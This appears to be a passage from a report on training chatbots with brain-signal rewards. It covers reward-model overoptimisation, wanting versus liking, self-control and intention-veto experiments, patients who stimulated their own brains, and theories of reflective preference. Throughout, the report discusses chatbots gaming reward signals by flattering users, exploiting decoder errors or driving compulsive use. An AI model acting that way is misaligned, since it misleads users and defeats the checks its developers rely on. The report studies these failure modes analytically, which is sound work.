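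A more cautious approach, called pessimism, lowers the score wherever the reward model's prediction is uncertain, so that strange answers no longer win because their scores were overestimated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n sampling. Pessimism should help with answers unlike anything in the training data, but it would not reduce flattery, because a reward model can predict confidently and correctly that people enjoy it.

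### Refreshing the decoder

Developers can also collect new data as training goes on, so that the reward model learns about the odd answers that training has produced. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might achieve in reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the true reward increases by

βd log k

With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 5, the true reward is about 1.0 after one round, 2.7 after two and 4.4 after four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.7. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and the pattern can't continue indefinitely.

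With brain data, each round means bringing people back to read the latest answers while wearing an EEG cap or lying in a scanner. That might be affordable for two or four rounds. But new recordings can correct only the decoder's errors. They won't correct a chatbot that has learned to flatter, because they will show that users really are pleased.

### Combining brain signals with ratings

Donoso's proposal adds a brain term to the ordinary reward. Adding the two signals is a poor way to make each protect against the other's weaknesses, because a very high score on one can offset a low score on the other. An answer that exploits an error in the decoder could score highest even if raters disliked it. A safer rule is to put both scores on the same scale and use the lower one, so that an answer has to do well on both.

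Checking answers with both raters and a decoder helps more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose raters accept 70% of wrong answers, as they did for the trained question-answering model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and a decoder accepts 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 35% of wrong answers get past both. If every wrong answer that gets past the decoder also gets past the raters, the figure is 50%, and the ratings add nothing to the decoder. Flattery would push the figure towards 50%, since the same pleasure raises both the rating and the brain response, while random muscle noise would push it towards 35%.

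Requiring both signals to be favourable also rejects more correct answers. It would be most likely to reject accurate but unwelcome advice, such as a warning that someone can't afford a loan.

### Measuring real responses instead of predicted ones

Recording from a person for every answer would remove the fourth arrow in the chain, and with it the reward model's errors. The monkey experiments show that direct recording is possible and makes optimisation more effective. But it isn't a solution, because the search in those experiments found images that drove real neurons even with no model to exploit.

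The main benefit of recording from live readers may be that it is slow. At four images a second, a monkey can view 60,000 images in about four hours. A person who needs a minute to read each answer would take 1,000 hours to read the same number of answers. A developer who had to rely on live readers could not optimise very hard, and would stay on the early part of the curve, where a higher score still means a better answer. A few live recordings would also be enough to check whether a reward model's predictions still hold for the answers training has produced.

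Developers could go further and keep the brain signal out of training, using it only to choose which answers an expert should check. The system would then get no direct reward for changing the signal, so the signal should stay informative for longer, though not indefinitely. People who doubt an answer tend to rate it lower, so training on ratings already favours answers that leave no doubt, including wrong ones.

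## Conflicting and unreflective impulses: evidence from experiments and patients

Suppose a neural decoder always accurately reported what was going on in someone's brain. It would show that the user with the business plan enjoys the praise, feels uneasy about the repayments and half remembers promising a sister never to borrow money again. The developer would still have to decide which of these reactions the chatbot should act on.

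People often feel conflicted like this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone can have preferences in all four layers at once, and they can conflict. In the experiments below, the brain signals that researchers can decode often reflect short-term wants but not the other three layers.

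### Wanting something without liking it

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems, even though we usually want the things we enjoy. They use "liking" to mean the pleasure of having something, and "wanting" to mean a pull towards it, which a cue such as the smell of cigarette smoke can set off. This pull differs from wanting in the everyday sense, because someone can sincerely want to give up smoking and still feel it.

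Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they came to this view. In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. After researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' reward regions, the rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. But they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more pleasure in it.

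Two other results make it less likely that lip-licking is just a reflex that survives when pleasure is gone. Rats without dopamine could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it. They also licked their lips more when researchers gave them a drug that made food tastier without acting on dopamine. Similarly, suppressing dopamine in people lowers how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

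Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This sensitivity can last for years after they stop using the drug, so they may crave it even though they no longer enjoy it and have decided to give it up. Not everyone accepts the whole account, and some prominent addiction researchers still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure.

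In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One gave them a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or measurable effect on the heart, and the other gave them salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often, yet insisted that they had tried both buttons equally and that both gave a placebo.

The users' behaviour revealed a pull towards cocaine that they couldn't report, and a good decoder might have found it too. Advocates of brain data hope to find this sort of hidden information, and it would be useful to a doctor treating the users' addiction. But an AI assistant that treated the pull as an instruction would order more cocaine.

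### Which of the two a reward signal measures

Most of the reward-related signals in this report are probably closer to wanting than to liking. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting with anticipating a reward and liking with evaluating it once it arrives. The nucleus accumbens activity that helped forecast Kickstarter funding came from people who were still deciding. Robinson and Berridge add that dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself.

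This is an inference, because fMRI measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine. The timing of a recording also matters, because activity in the medial prefrontal cortex can track how much people want something they are about to choose or how pleasant they find something they are experiencing.

Liking would be harder for a developer to measure from brain signals than wanting. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who describe the brain systems behind wanting as large and robust, and those behind liking as smaller and fragile. Smaller systems are harder to record, especially without surgery. In the rat experiments, researchers measured liking by watching the animals' faces, which requires only a camera.

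A chatbot trained on brain signals of wanting could learn to make people open the app forty times a day without enjoying it much. Training it on signals of liking would avoid that, but people like flattery, so the user with the loan plan would be no better off.

### What dieters' valuation signals left out

Valuation signals might seem more promising, since they are supposed to combine everything that matters to a choice. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) tested whether these signals do so when temptation conflicts with a long-term goal.

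The researchers recruited people who said they were on a diet and put them in an fMRI scanner. The volunteers rated 50 foods for taste and then, separately, for health. For each volunteer, the researchers picked one food that the volunteer had rated neutral on both. The volunteer then chose between this food and each of the others, on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". The researchers picked one of the choices at random and carried it out, so volunteers had a reason to take every choice seriously.

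Based on these choices, the researchers classed 19 volunteers as self-controllers, who turned down most foods that were tasty but unhealthy. Another 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was higher when people chose a food more strongly. This activity reflected both taste and health ratings in the self-controllers, but only taste ratings in the others.

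A simple formula shows what this means for a decoder. Suppose people score taste and health from −2 to 2, and the value of a food is

value = taste + w × health

where w is how much weight the person gives to health. A doughnut scores 2 for taste and −2 for health. For a self-controller with w at 1.5, its value is −1, and they refuse it. For someone with w at 0, its value is 2, and they eat it. A perfect decoder of the valuation signal would output −1 for one dieter and 2 for the other. Both outputs would correctly predict what the person was about to do, but the second would leave out the diet.

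The dieters who chose by taste knew which foods were unhealthy, because they had rated them for health a short time earlier. Their ratings therefore contained information relevant to their diet that the researchers could not detect in the valuation signal. A developer who wanted to help them keep to the diet would have learned more from the ratings than from the signal.

The researchers sorted people by their choices, so some of the 18 may not have lapsed. They may have reasonably decided that one snack in a laboratory wouldn't matter. We can't tell a lapse from a change of plan by looking at the valuation signal, for the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer couldn't separate goals from flaws.

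The researchers also looked at the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the upper side of the frontal lobe that helps hold goals in mind. It was more active when people resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. Among the self-controllers, those with more activity there had a weaker valuation response to tempting foods. The researchers concluded that this region adjusts the valuation signal to account for health, probably through a third region, since they found no direct link between the two. This fits the data, but fMRI shows only that the regions' activity was related. To show that the dorsolateral region causes the change, an experiment would have to disrupt it.

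If they are right, the same person's valuation signal will weight their long-term goals differently depending on how much control they are exerting. A recording taken when the user is tired might show how much they value the plan when those goals get almost no weight.

### An intention that people can still cancel

Decoders of intention have a related problem, because people prepare many actions they then decide against. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested how late people can still cancel a movement.

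They used the readiness potential, a slow change in EEG voltage that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Ten volunteers played a "duel" against a computer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by members of the same group, describes the game in detail. Each volunteer sat in front of a light and a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed the button with their foot while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red.

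At first the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the recordings to train a decoder to detect upcoming movements. Then they used the decoder to turn the light red whenever it detected that the volunteer was about to move. Volunteers won about two-thirds of the rounds with the random light, but only about a third with the decoder. In roughly 20% of rounds they pressed the button despite the red light, and in about 15% they began to move but stopped in time.

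In the remaining rounds, the light turned red and the volunteers didn't move. The decoder might have raised a false alarm, or the volunteers might have been about to move and cancelled. A different EEG sign of movement preparation appeared in these rounds but not when the light turned red at random, so the volunteers did cancel a movement in at least some of these rounds.

The volunteers could almost always cancel without moving if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. Another method described in *Probing for Intentions* puts this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds.

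In 40% of rounds, the decoder made its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the volunteers pressed the button. So similar brain activity could be followed by a press when the light stayed green and by no movement when it turned red. An early reading can correctly identify what someone is preparing to do, even though they may still not do it.

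Suppose the chatbot could submit the loan application as soon as it decoded the user's intention to click "Apply". This would save half a second, but the user would lose the chance to change their mind in that time. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* recommends against using such early signals to trigger critical actions.

A decoder that acted on early intentions would hurt some people more than others. *The Compass of Commitment* points out that keeping a commitment can mean repeatedly suppressing plans for movements that would break it. For example, someone trying not to send an angry message may prepare to press "Send" several times and stop each time. The decoder would send the message the first time they prepared to press the button.

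The duel had low stakes, and the volunteers stopped because of a red light, not because they had reconsidered. The readiness potential may also be of little use for important choices. *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which it was almost absent before deliberate decisions based on value. Deciding whether to take out a loan is much more like those decisions than like pressing a pedal at a random moment.

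The 2021 study tested whether people can control the readiness potential. The researchers showed volunteers a score for its size after each of 300 pedal presses and asked them to find a mental strategy for making it smaller. They found no evidence that any of the 19 people whose data they analysed could do this. That supports the claim that some brain signals are hard to fake. But someone who can't suppress a signal can stop a device from acting on it only by cancelling the movement in time, and only if the device waits.

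### Patients who could stimulate their own brains

A system that optimises for a reward signal will act to increase it, and a few patients have been able to do this directly, through electrodes implanted in their brains. These cases show what repeated stimulation of the brain's reward system can do to a person. They aren't evidence of how well a decoder would work, because the doctors were stimulating the brain rather than decoding it.

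In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, described the most famous and most disturbing case, a young man called patient B-19. Heath's team had implanted electrodes in several parts of his brain, including the septal region, near the nucleus accumbens, and gave him a device to stimulate himself with. He pressed its button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the team took the device away. Berridge and others have since questioned whether he felt intense pleasure or mainly an urge to press again, and the published descriptions don't settle it.

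Heath was trying to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. The team arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. His sexuality was not an illness, and as a psychiatric patient he had little freedom to refuse. Heath had been implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients since 1950, and critics have long questioned whether the patients gave meaningful consent or benefited from the surgery. The account of B-19 comes from the people who ran the experiment, and no one could ethically repeat it to check.

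Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a second case in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a middle-aged woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve severe chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and found that the stimulation produced erotic feelings. Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself at close to full power, although this sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

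According to Portenoy's report, the patient sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. A decoder of wanting would have correctly detected a very strong desire for more current. But at least some of the time, she also wanted to be rid of that desire.

The third patient discussed the question with his doctor. He was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and he already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens that helped with his symptoms. When he came to have his battery replaced, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published the case in 2012. Nautilus gives these figures:

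| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient with about normal levels of happiness and anxiety and drained the expensive battery more slowly. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient accepted this but after a while stopped coming to his check-ups.

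An AI system that set the voltage either to maximise his happiness rating or to minimise his anxiety rating would have chosen 4 volts. Replacing the ratings with a perfect decoder of either feeling would presumably have led to the same setting. The lower setting came from a conversation about what the next few months should be like, which involved reasons that neither rating covered.

A day later, at the moderate setting, the patient asked for more current and gave a reason, so it would be too simple to call 4 volts the impulse and 3 volts the considered choice. But the stimulation may itself have influenced his request. No recording of his brain could have shown whether he or his doctor was right about how happy he should be.

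We should be careful about generalising from three people. All three had serious illnesses, doctors publish unusual cases because they are unusual, and an electric current does not activate the brain the way a conversation does. Many patients with electrodes in or near the reward system show nothing like this. Schlaepfer told Nautilus that when his team set the current too high in a neighbouring nerve tract, the worst reaction was a tingling feeling, as if from too much coffee. However, there is some broader support from Robinson and Berridge, who discuss an addiction-like syndrome in Parkinson's patients taking medicine that acts on the dopamine system.

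### Having a desire and endorsing it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers a way to describe the conflict in Portenoy's patient. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want the drug, or wishing to act on the desire to stay clean instead.

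Frankfurt imagined two addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants the desire to abstain to prevail. The willing addict is content with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Someone who wants to help them needs to know which is which, but can't tell from their behaviour, because both take the drug, or from a decoder that reads only the craving.

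A more complete decoder might also pick up the second-order desire, at least while the person was thinking about it. But we would still need a reason to give that desire priority. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order desire is itself only a desire and doesn't gain authority by being about another one.

This objection matters in practice. A gay man in 1972 might have wished he were attracted to women because everyone around him treated his attractions as an illness. Acting on that second-order desire could have done him great harm. Kanwal and Tran describe feminist and anti-racist scholarship that makes a similar point about people who have adapted their preferences to unequal conditions. Asking the man what he wanted would not solve the problem either, since he might sincerely have asked for treatment to change his attractions.

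This is why "reflective preference" usually means what someone would endorse after learning the relevant facts and having time to think without pressure, not just a second-order desire. People can still disagree about which facts are relevant and what counts as pressure.

### Decoding the reflection as well

Advocates of brain data can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that reflection is brain activity too. If a reading taken during the praise captures only pleasure, the developer could take another after the user has seen the correct repayments and slept on it. The evidence above doesn't show that considered judgements are impossible to decode.

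But someone has to get the user to reflect before there is anything to record. The obvious way is to show them the repayments and ask whether they still want the loan, and they can simply answer that question. A decoder would add something only if they couldn't answer or wouldn't answer honestly.

A later reading can also be influenced. People tend to value an option more after they have chosen it, and Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. A user who has taken out the loan may convince themselves that it was wise. If developers trained a chatbot on approval decoded a month later, training would favour advice that people came to appreciate, but also advice that led them to justify a mistake.

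A more modest proposal is to use the decoder to detect conflict and then ask the person about it. The decoder then doesn't have to determine which side should win, and its errors do less harm. Suppose people would regret 100 out of 1,000 decisions, and a decoder flags 70 of those along with 180 of the others. If the system blocked every flagged decision, it would wrongly block 180. If it only asked "Are you sure?", 70 of its 250 questions would be about decisions people would regret. Asking about 250 decisions at random would catch only about 25.

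The system would need to measure the right kind of conflict. In the study by Hare and colleagues, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with self-control, was more active when dieters resisted temptation than when they gave in. A system that asked questions whenever activity there was high would mostly interrupt people who were already restraining themselves, and would miss many of those who needed to be asked. The error response to a suspicious repayment figure might work better, if a decoder could detect it reliably during ordinary reading.

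Developers should also compare any such decoder with simpler signs of conflict. People usually take longer to choose when they are torn, and a computer can easily measure that delay. For a decision as serious as a loan, the chatbot could ask everyone to confirm the next day, much as some laws already give borrowers a cooling-off period.

### Can we decide which state counts without asking?

If a developer wanted to avoid asking people altogether, they would need a rule for choosing between conflicting brain states. Several rules sound plausible, but each goes wrong in a familiar case:

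- The strongest desire wins. This would give Portenoy's patient more current.
- The desire that lasts longest wins. Cravings can return for years after someone gives up a drug.
- The latest desire wins. The latest one may come at midnight, after an hour of persuasion.
- The desire that involves most self-control wins. Someone with anorexia may use a great deal of self-control to refuse food they need.

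We recognise these as failures because we know, or can imagine, what the people would say in better circumstances, or because we think the result would harm them, and neither judgement comes from the recording.

Researchers could instead try to learn what endorsement looks like in the brain by asking many people which of their conflicting desires they stand by, then training a decoder to predict the answers from brain signals. This might work, and researchers would then not need to ask a question every time. The decoder could be valuable for someone who is conscious but unable to communicate. However, its training labels would still come from what people say.

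Deliberate actions can sometimes replace words. Portenoy's patient took a side in her own conflict when she asked her family to keep the stimulator from her, and handing it to them without speaking would have shown much the same. Families and doctors rely on this sort of evidence when they care for people who can't speak. We still need something the person has said or done as a considered response to the conflict, and a recording of the conflict doesn't provide that.

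Suppose the user has seen the repayments, waited a week and decided to take the loan, but the decoder's output indicates that they don't endorse the decision. That disagreement is a good reason to ask them again. If they give the same answer, overruling them would require strong evidence that the decoder identifies their considered wishes more accurately than they do. Researchers would have to show that people who went ahead in such cases later agreed that the decoder had been right.

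### Clicks and quick ratings capture impulses too

Ordinary alignment signals aren't safe from these problems either. A thumbs-up takes a second to give and can record the pleasure of being praised as accurately as an electrode could. Engagement on social media can conflict with what users say they want, as the Twitter study found for political posts. In the dieting study, neither the choices nor the valuation signals of the 18 people who chose by taste reflected health. The cocaine users' button presses reflected an impulse that most of us would not want a machine to act on.

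The timing and conditions of a measurement therefore matter more than whether it records brain activity or behavior. A considered statement made after a week is likely to be better evidence of what someone prefers on reflection than a click, and a brain recording made after a week may be better evidence than one made during the praise.

Words have one practical advantage over clicks and brain recordings because people can use them to give instructions about their future impulses. A recovering gambler can tell an assistant on Monday, "If I ask you to place a bet on Saturday, refuse, even if I insist." On Saturday, the craving may be the strongest impulse in the gambler's brain, and the assistant will need Monday's instruction to know how to respond.
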